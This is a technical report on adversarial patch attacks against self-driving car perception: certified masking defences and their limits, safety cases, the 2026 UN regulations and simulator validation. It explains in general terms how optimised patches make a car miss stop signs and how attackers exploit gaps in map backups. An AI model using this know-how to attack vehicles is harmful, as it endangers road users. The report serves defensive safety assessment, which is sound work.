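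$$\text{images a real patch can produce} \;\subseteq\; \text{images the proof covers}$$

If the system is safe for every image on the right, it is safe for every image on the left. Wong and colleagues reasoned similarly when they replaced a driving model's output with a constant turn, because no patch could make the model steer more persistently.

For patches, a convenient set is every image an attacker can make by changing the pixels in one small region. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) defend an image classifier by covering parts of the image with blank masks. They prove that the classifier can withstand all of these changes on some images.

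The masks must be large and numerous enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if each mask starts $s$ pixels after the previous one, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide requires masks at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is 32 pixels wide, which is about 2% of the area. Masks 64 pixels wide can then start 33 pixels apart, with the final one flush with the edge. This takes six positions in each direction, or 36 masks in total.

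The defended classifier labels an image as follows:

1. It applies each mask on its own and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If all the two-mask results agree with the one-mask label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

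Let $x$ be a clean image with the correct label $y$, $F$ the ordinary classifier and $M$ the set of masks. Write $x \odot m$ for the image with mask $m$ applied. The image is certified if

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in M$$

In the example, this takes 666 checks, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs. The checks use only the clean image $x$. To see why they guarantee the label, suppose an attacker adds a patch to produce $x'$. Some mask $m^*$ covers the whole patch, so $x' \odot m^*$ is identical to $x \odot m^*$, and the classifier labels it $y$.

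If all the one-mask labels agree, they must all be $y$, because $m^*$ gives $y$. The first step then returns the correct label.

If they disagree, let $m$ be any mask that gives a wrong label. When the second step adds $m^*$, it removes the patch and leaves $x \odot m \odot m^*$. The certificate guarantees that this image is labelled $y$, so the wrong label fails the test. If $y$ is a minority label, $m^*$ passes, because the certificate covers the image left by every second mask. If $y$ is the majority label, every minority label is wrong and fails, so the third step returns $y$. The defended classifier therefore returns the correct label in every case.

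The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the entire defence and chooses colours that no printer can reproduce. The certificate therefore covers the real patch as well as a simulated version that is too pale or too sharp. The proof also doesn't rely on a search for attacks, which could miss some.

The certificates still depend on the clean image. Those computed for CARLA frames apply only to those frames, and a real camera might produce a slightly different image for which the checks fail. A team can avoid this problem by certifying ordinary road photographs, without simulating an attack.

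On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of the test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. This figure is a lower bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on those images, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper bound. The uncertified images may or may not be vulnerable.

### Where the guarantee stops

The certificate holds only if the attacker uses a single small region of the image. A patch of fixed physical size looks larger as the car approaches, so one that covers 2% of the image at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres and 32% at 5 metres. A certificate for patches of up to 2% therefore stops applying to this patch once the car is closer than 20 metres. At long range, a sign may be so small in the image that the allowed patch could cover it completely, and then no defence that uses only that image can recover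 the sign.

The guarantee also fails if there are two patches in different places, although Xiang and colleagues analyse an extension that allows for them. That extension may not cover a flickering lamp that adds stripes to the whole sign. It does not cover a bright screen that makes the camera change its exposure, because this alters every pixel.

Certified defences can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Most earlier ones limited each part of the network to a small area of the image, and the best of them classified about 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while undefended models reached 80% to 90%. The masking defence reached 83.9%, but it has to run the classifier many times. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds of masking with one, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. They assume a single rectangular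 patch of known size.

A further difficulty is that a car never receives the clean version of a patched image. The masking defence returns the correct label for a patched image if the clean version was certified, but it cannot issue a certificate from the patched image itself. The certificate requires every masked version to have the same label as the unmasked image. If the patch has changed that label, the mask that covers the patch changes it back, so the labels disagree (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, *MRCert*, 2026). The paper's method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some patched images directly. With patches 16 pixels wide, it achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked ImageNet images.

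An automated car also needs the positions of objects, which classifiers don't provide. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, so a system could identify both a pedestrian and a bicycle but not locate them. The term "certified detection" can mislead, because in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) it means a guaranteed warning that a patch is present, not the detection of objects. Such a warning is useful if a driver can take over, but in a car with nobody at the wheel, an attacker could keep triggering it.

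ObjectSeeker certifies that an object detector will find particular objects despite a patch meant to hide them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that it reduces performance on clean images by only about 1%. But when Zheng and colleagues tested it against one attack on a detector, it scored 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet, which offers no certification. The attack used a standard patch that was not designed to get around either defence. A better attack could greatly lower NutNet's score, but it could not hide any object that ObjectSeeker had certified, as long as the patch stayed within the assumed limits. The choice between them depends on whether the team wants a good result against a known attack or a guarantee against unknown attacks within those limits.

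To support a claim about safe driving, a defence has to certify enough frames in a row, not just single frames. With the settings described earlier, the tracker needs to detect a stop sign in six consecutive frames. If all six are certified, it will pick up the sign even if the attacker uses a different patch in each frame. But if 62.1% of frames were certified, independently of one another, only about 6% of six-frame sequences would be fully certified. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true share could be much higher. A team would have to measure it on complete approaches to a sign, counting only the frames before the braking point.

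### How to word the claim

The wordings below cannot simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a certificate for small patches provides no assurance about large ones, which an ordinary simulated test may have included.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| "Resists these attacks in this simulator" | The full list of attacks, with results for each scene, and controls with no patch, a random patch and no defence | Nesti and colleagues, in the scenes where the defences worked |
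| "Resists the adaptive attacks we could find in this simulator" | A fresh search through the final version of the defence, with its budget and its success at finding planted weaknesses | Hingun and colleagues, on photographs instead of simulated drives |
| "Weakens printed versions of these attacks" | Physical trials with and without the defence, on patches and frames chosen before the results are known | Zheng and colleagues, for most of the defences that did well digitally |
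| "Keeps the simulated car driving safely under these attacks" | Closed-loop drives that count every kind of incident, including those the defence causes | None of the defence studies above |
| "Certified for this attack set on this share of images" | A proof, the exact size, shape and number of regions, and clean images that represent the intended use | Xiang and colleagues |
| "No patch up to this size can make the real car run a stop sign" | Certificates for enough frames on each approach, evidence that real patches stay within the assumed region, and a demonstration that the rest of the car responds correctly | None of the defence studies above |

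## What can a safety case for an automated vehicle infer from simulated attack tests?

A manufacturer that wants to put a driverless car on public roads has to show that the whole car is acceptably safe, not just that a defence withstood some patches. It does this in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The manufacturer can include simulated attack tests in the evidence, but has to explain what they imply about the real car.

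### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle, such as "the car stops at stop signs". The manufacturer divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a design document. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A simulated test supports a claim about a real car only if the simulator is accurate enough, so the simulator's accuracy is another claim that needs evidence.

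A defeater is a reason why an argument may fail. Suppose a team reports that no patch made its simulated car run a stop sign in 500 drives. A reviewer might reply that:

- someone has made a real car of the same model run a sign with a patch
- the search was too weak to find a working patch
- a bug stopped the patch from loading in half of the drives.

A successful attack on the real car would disprove the claim. A weak search or a loading bug would leave it unsupported, although it might still be true.

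The manufacturer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the car or a narrower claim. If it can do none of these, the safety case should record the doubt so that whoever approves the car can take it into account. This approach suits robustness claims because nobody can test every attack, but people can list the ways a test might mislead them and deal with each one. The list may still omit defeaters that nobody has thought of.

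A successful simulated attack is a defeater for a claim that the car is safe, even if the result is inconclusive. In the probability model described earlier, one simulated success raised the probability of vulnerability from 10% to about 41%. That is too high to ignore, so the manufacturer should have to show that the attack fails on the real car or fix the weakness. A search that finds no attack is less useful. It helps the manufacturer answer the objection that nobody looked for attacks, and a better search makes that answer stronger.

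### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. Countries voted to add the same requirements to two international agreements (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement, which does not require this and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Neither regulation covers driver-assistance systems.

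R185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. GTR 26 works through national law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, and must explain why in writing if it decides that it can't.

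Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, calls this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

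Manufacturers have to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by a company that sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs of R185. Assessors check whether the combined results are enough to support the claims in the safety case. The tests must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", and the manufacturer must state the metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria.

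A proposed amendment dated 10 June 2026 would add a paragraph to GTR 26 requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and programs connected to it), according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). ADS stands for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as informal, so the adopted wording may differ. The requirement would be good for security because reviewers could raise each documented limitation as a defeater. If a manufacturer documents that its camera model exposes all rows at once, for example, a reviewer knows that a failed search for attacks in that simulator is no evidence that flickering-lamp attacks would fail.

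In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for judging whether a virtual test environment is fit for evaluating automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the scheme assesses how the environment performs, how its developers built it and how people use it. Manufacturers can use the resulting assessment to support an application under R185, but they still have to meet the regulation's requirements.

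The scheme's scope excludes the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors, and does not extend to the performance of the driving system (ISO, 2026). A simulator could therefore qualify without anyone having checked under this scheme whether its camera model, the part that matters most for patches, reproduces a printed pattern accurately. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) partly fills this gap by setting out what developers should document to show that a sensor model is credible within a particular simulator.

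### Do the rules cover deliberate attackers?

The passages of R185 that Foretellix quotes deal with driving situations, which the regulation divides into nominal (normal driving), critical (prompt action is needed to avoid a crash or make it less severe) and failure (something is faulty, such as a broken sensor). A stop sign with an adversarial patch on it doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because the car has no fault and, if the attack works, doesn't detect that it needs to act.

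A manufacturer could reasonably count a defaced sign as a foreseeable condition, since people put stickers on signs. But tests with ordinary stickers cover careless vandalism, and they are weak evidence of how the car would handle a pattern that someone has optimised against its detector. "Coverage" in R185 also differs from simulator coverage. A manufacturer could use a simulator that cannot show any infrared attacks to test every kind of road, weather and traffic that the car will meet.

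Deliberate attacks fall mainly under cybersecurity rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes GTR 26 as consistent with UN R155, an existing cybersecurity regulation. A related standard for testing automated driving on motorways excludes cybersecurity, according to its scope in BSI's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework*.

R155 doesn't clearly cover printed patches either. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is an electronic component, but it works normally when it photographs a patch. The regulation's list of threats includes hacked servers, false satellite-positioning messages, interference with sensors and a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor, but it doesn't mention altered road signs. The listed remedy for tampering with the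 vehicle's hardware is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help when the attacker only touches a sign on a public street.

However, R155 requires an exhaustive risk assessment that considers the listed threats and "any other relevant risk". Researchers have published attacks on road signs since 2017, so an approval authority would have good grounds to ask about them. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that R155's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that the camera-pipeline survey used to rate printed patches and sensor attacks. The standard can therefore cover such attacks if someone includes them in the list of threats to assess.

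R155 requires manufacturers to mitigate risks proportionately rather than prove that no attack exists, so they may accept the risk of an attack that is very hard to carry out or does little harm. This is a sensible way to assess risk, but the safety case then has to present the result as a judgement about risk, not as a claim of robustness.

A manufacturer could easily end up with no team responsible for patches. The safety team may regard them as a security matter, while the security team may concentrate on hacked computers and networks. The manufacturer can avoid this by putting an explicit claim about altered signs in the safety case and making one team responsible for it.

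### What validating a simulator adds

Validating a simulator against reality makes spurious successes less likely, which helps vulnerability claims most. In the probability model, cutting the chance of a spurious success from 5% to 1% would raise the probability of vulnerability after a successful attack from 86% to 97%. The probability of vulnerability after a failed search would remain 42%, unless validation also led the team to add missing effects or correct attacks that the simulator had rendered too weakly.

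For a robustness claim, the manufacturer needs a limit on the simulator's error. Let $m(a)$ be the real car's safety margin under attack $a$, and $\hat m(\hat a)$ the simulated car's margin under the simulated version, with a margin of zero or less counting as a failure. Suppose that for every attack in a set $B$, the two margins differ by at most $d$:

$$|m(a) - \hat m(\hat a)| \le d \quad \text{for all } a \in B$$

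If the simulated margin is also greater than $d$ for every attack in $B$, then

$$m(a) \;\ge\; \hat m(\hat a) - d \;>\; 0 \quad \text{for all } a \in B$$

and the real car is robust to every attack in the set.

For example, a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop with hard braking. Its margin at a stop sign is the distance at which it registers the sign minus this stopping distance. If the simulated car registers the sign at least 32 m away whatever patch is on the sign, its margin is at least 12 m. If the real car's registration distance never differs from the simulated one by more than 5 m, the real car's margin is at least 7 m.

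The same limit helps interpret successful attacks. If a patch makes the simulated car register the sign 8 m too late, the real car will be at least 3 m too late. If the simulated car is only 3 m too late, the real car might still stop in time. For a successful attack, the limit has to hold only for the patch that the team found, and the team can print and test that patch.

Validation usually samples typical cases, and the average error can be very low even when some errors are large, as in Yuan and Zhang's matched photographs and renderings. The robustness argument depends on the largest error that any attack in the set can produce.

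The largest error in a random sample is not enough either. If a team tests 100 randomly chosen patches and the error never exceeds 5 m, it can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of patches chosen the same way would exceed it. In a library of a million patches, that could be as many as about 30,000, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who works with the real car will also tend to find patches that the simulator wrongly shows to be harmless, because the manufacturer hasn't defended against those.

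The choice of margin also matters. If the team measures how far from the line the car stops, a tiny rendering error can change the margin greatly. The simulated car might detect the sign and stop a metre short, while the real car narrowly fails to detect it and drives through. No useful value of $d$ exists for a quantity that jumps like this. The distance at which the car detects the sign may vary more smoothly, but the team would have to check this, since a patch could also prevent the car from detecting the sign at all.

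Even a proven limit on the error applies only to the attacks in $B$. If $B$ contains only printed patches up to a certain size, the argument doesn't cover a larger patch or a lamp aimed at the sign. Similarly, for hazards in general, guidance from the University of York holds that simulation is better at showing that a car copes with known triggering conditions (circumstances that provoke dangerous behaviour) than with unknown ones. According to the guidance, developers must also validate a simulation before it can contribute significantly to a safety case, and some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

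### What 3,000 runs without a failure can show

Manufacturers also test cars in large numbers of randomly generated simulations. If a team sees no failure in 3,000 independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, by the bound for repeated trials given earlier. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

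The result holds only for runs drawn the same way. If the program picks weather, traffic and faded signs at random, with roughly the frequencies found on real roads, the limit helps estimate ordinary risk in the simulated world. The team must start counting again if it changes the software after a failure.

Attackers search for patches that work rather than picking them at random. Random noise had no effect on TCP, the driving agent that Wong and colleagues stopped with an optimised patch. A team could run 3,000 drives past random patterns without a failure and learn almost nothing about the optimised one. If one random pattern in a billion worked, 3,000 drives would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of including one, while an attacker with a good search method could use a working pattern every time.

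Random testing can still help if the team separates what the attacker chooses from what happens by chance. Let $a$ be the patch, which the attacker chooses, and $x$ the weather and traffic, drawn from a distribution $D$. A useful claim is then

$$P_{x \sim D}(\text{failure} \mid a, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

The team searches for the worst patches and tests each one in many random conditions. To be 95% confident that none of 100 patches causes a failure in more than 1% of conditions, it needs about 760 failure-free drives per patch, or 76,000 in total. This establishes how reliably the car withstands those 100 patches in the simulator, but not whether another patch would succeed. An attacker may also choose some of the conditions, for instance by waiting for low sun, so the team should include those conditions in the search.

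### Why developers rely on simulation

Despite these limits, manufacturers still have good reason to use simulation, because it is much faster than track testing. At 30 seconds per drive, 76,000 simulated drives would take one computer about 26 days, or 100 computers about six hours. The same number of approaches on a test track, at five minutes each, would take more than two years of eight-hour days, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them whenever an update changed how the car recognises signs.

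Testing every driving scenario on public roads is also impractical and sometimes unsafe, as Highways News notes. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve told the magazine that simulation is "at the core of any credible safety case". London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft of GTR 26 makes simulation a legal requirement rather than an optional step. Wayve depends on simulation and London's employer, rFpro, sells simulators, so both have a commercial interest in this view. But it is hard to see how else anyone could test thousands of patches on a complete car.

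Relying only on physical tests would avoid rendering errors but make the search for attacks much weaker. SysAdv's improved stop signs were optimised on a computer, and printing random patterns and driving past them would not have produced them. Developers can use simulation to find the most dangerous attacks and physical tests to check them. The manufacturer goes wrong only if it treats a simulated search that finds no successful attack as proof that physical tests are unnecessary.

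### A worked argument about a patch on a stop sign

Suppose a manufacturer wants to include this claim in its safety case:

"No single printed patch up to 25 cm square, fixed to the face of a stop sign, makes this car run the sign at any speed up to 35 mph."

Such a patch covers about 13% of a standard 30-inch American stop sign. The manufacturer can split the claim into two parts. The first is that the car registers the sign while it still has room to stop, whatever the patch looks like. The second is that the car stops once it has registered the sign. Ordinary brake tests supply much of the evidence for the second part. Attack tests mostly concern whether the car registers the sign in time and keeps it in memory.

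| Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated search found no patch that made the car run the sign | The search may have missed one | The same search finds planted weaknesses, and an outside team with full knowledge of the car finds no working patch |
| The simulated car always registered the sign at least 32 m away | The real camera may register it later | Approaches to printed patches on a track, including patches that two renderers draw differently |
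| The patches also failed in simulated night drives | A real sign reflects headlights strongly and a paper patch may not, so the contrast may be wrong | Night trials, or a claim limited to daylight |
| A map tells the car where to stop if the camera misses a sign | The map may lack a new or temporary sign | Driverless operation only on recently checked roads |
| The car stops within 20 m from 35 mph | The road may be wet | Braking tests on wet surfaces, and a lower speed limit in rain |
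| No car in service has run a patched sign | Perhaps nobody has tried, or nobody noticed | Comparison of every drive with the map, and inspection of signs that cars misread |
| The current software passed every test | An update may bring back a weakness | A new search and a smaller set of physical trials for each release |

A certificate like those described for image classifiers would resolve the doubt about the search more fully, but only if it covered enough frames from each approach to the sign and the sign was large enough in the image.

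#### Physical trials

The manufacturer should print some of the patches that did best in the simulator and some that appeared harmless there, because the second group tests whether the simulator understates attacks. For each patch, the car should also approach an unpatched sign as a control. If the car obeys the sign in all 60 approaches with patches, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is still about 5% for that mix of patches and conditions.

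The team can learn more by recording how far away the car registered the sign. A car that registers it at 21 m and one that registers it at 40 m both pass, but the first has only a metre to spare. These distances also show directly how large the simulator's error was for each patch. If the error exceeds the 5 m assumed in the argument, the manufacturer has to correct the simulator or find a different argument, even if the car never ran the sign.

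This measurement is harder with software that uses a single neural network for the whole driving task, since it may never output a sign detection. The team could instead record where the car starts to brake, but would find it harder to tell why the car braked late. A paper from Japan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes this kind of problem for the UN rules and lists limited visibility into decisions and poor reproducibility among the concerns.

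Teams can also combine simulation with real hardware before they try a complete attack on a track. *MetAdv*, the platform that uses CARLA's renderer alongside a differentiable one, supports software-in-the-loop testing, where the driving program runs on an ordinary computer and everything else is simulated. It also supports hardware-in-the-loop testing, which adds physical hardware, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which connects the simulation to a physical vehicle. *MetAdv* includes ten physical attacks and lists cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed, as well as two small laboratory robots, among the vehicles it can test.

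Each kind of test can address different defeaters. A test with the car's own computer can show that the software processes frames more slowly than it did in the simulation, and a test with the real car can show a delay in the brakes. But if the simulator sends its images straight to the car's computer, no real camera has photographed the patch, so the most important doubt about the simulated result remains. To address it, the team has to put a printed patch in front of a real camera.

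*MetAdv* also records how often a human driver takes over, as a sign of how well the driving system copes with an attack. A nervous driver may intervene when the car would have stopped by itself, so the team needs to compare takeovers with and without the patch. *MetAdv* is a short demonstration paper that gives no attack success rates and doesn't compare simulated results with physical ones. It shows how a manufacturer could gather evidence for a safety case, but it doesn't provide evidence that a particular car is safe.

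#### Independent sensing

R155 suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, and a map of stop signs is one such source. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss a sign half the time and the map omits one sign in 1,000. If the two failures were independent and the patched sign were chosen at random, the car would miss the sign on about 1 in 2,000 approaches.

An attacker can look for a sign that the map omits, such as one put up last week for roadworks. At that sign, the car fails half the time. Multiplying the failure rates of the detector and the map is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker can choose a place where the backup is missing. A second camera may not help much either, because two detectors trained on similar images may miss the same patched sign.

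The safety case therefore has to show what the car does at signs that only the camera can find. One solution is to let the car drive without a human only on roads the manufacturer has checked recently, and to make it slow down wherever the road differs from the map.

#### Operating limits

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive. A smaller domain makes the claim easier to support. For example, if the domain includes only lower speeds, the car needs less room to stop, so it can recognize the sign later and still obey it.

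But a lower speed limit can help some cars a lot and others not at all. In the SysAdv experiments at 25 mph, the simulated car with one detector rarely ran the redesigned sign, but with another detector it ran the sign every time. The manufacturer also has to search for attack patches again at the new speed, because an attacker would design a patch for the shorter distances at which the car now decides whether to stop.

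The manufacturer has to enforce any limit that the argument relies on. If the claim covers only daylight, the manufacturer must either prevent the car from driving itself at night or add a separate argument for night driving to the safety case.

#### In-service monitoring

R185 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after sale, and R155 requires them to report on new cyber-attacks at least once a year. Monitoring can reveal attacks that nobody thought of during testing, but it works only if the manufacturer looks for the right events.

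The European Commission has studied indicators that might warn of danger before a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes and found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a car that runs a patched stop sign at an empty junction has no vehicle ahead of it, so this indicator would not detect the mistake.

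Reporting rules could also miss a patch attack. Draft guidance for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes a reportable cybersecurity incident partly as a threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, which is one of the car's computers. A patch leaves every computer intact, so a manufacturer might not report it as a cybersecurity incident. It would be better to require a report whenever a car fails to register a sign that the map or another car has recorded. Most of these reports would involve dirty or missing signs, but someone would have to check whether a patch was the cause.

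A clean record at a million stop signs would be strong evidence that the cars handle ordinary signs, but if none of those signs had a patch on it, the record would not show how the cars respond to patches. The manufacturer could learn more by inviting researchers to attack its cars on a closed track and publishing the results, including the attacks that failed.

If one of those researchers prints a 25 cm patch that makes the car run the stop sign, the claim is false, however many simulated drives supported it. The manufacturer should specify in the safety case how it will respond to such an attack. For example, it could restrict the cars to roads where the map lists every stop sign until it has fixed the weakness and repeated the search.
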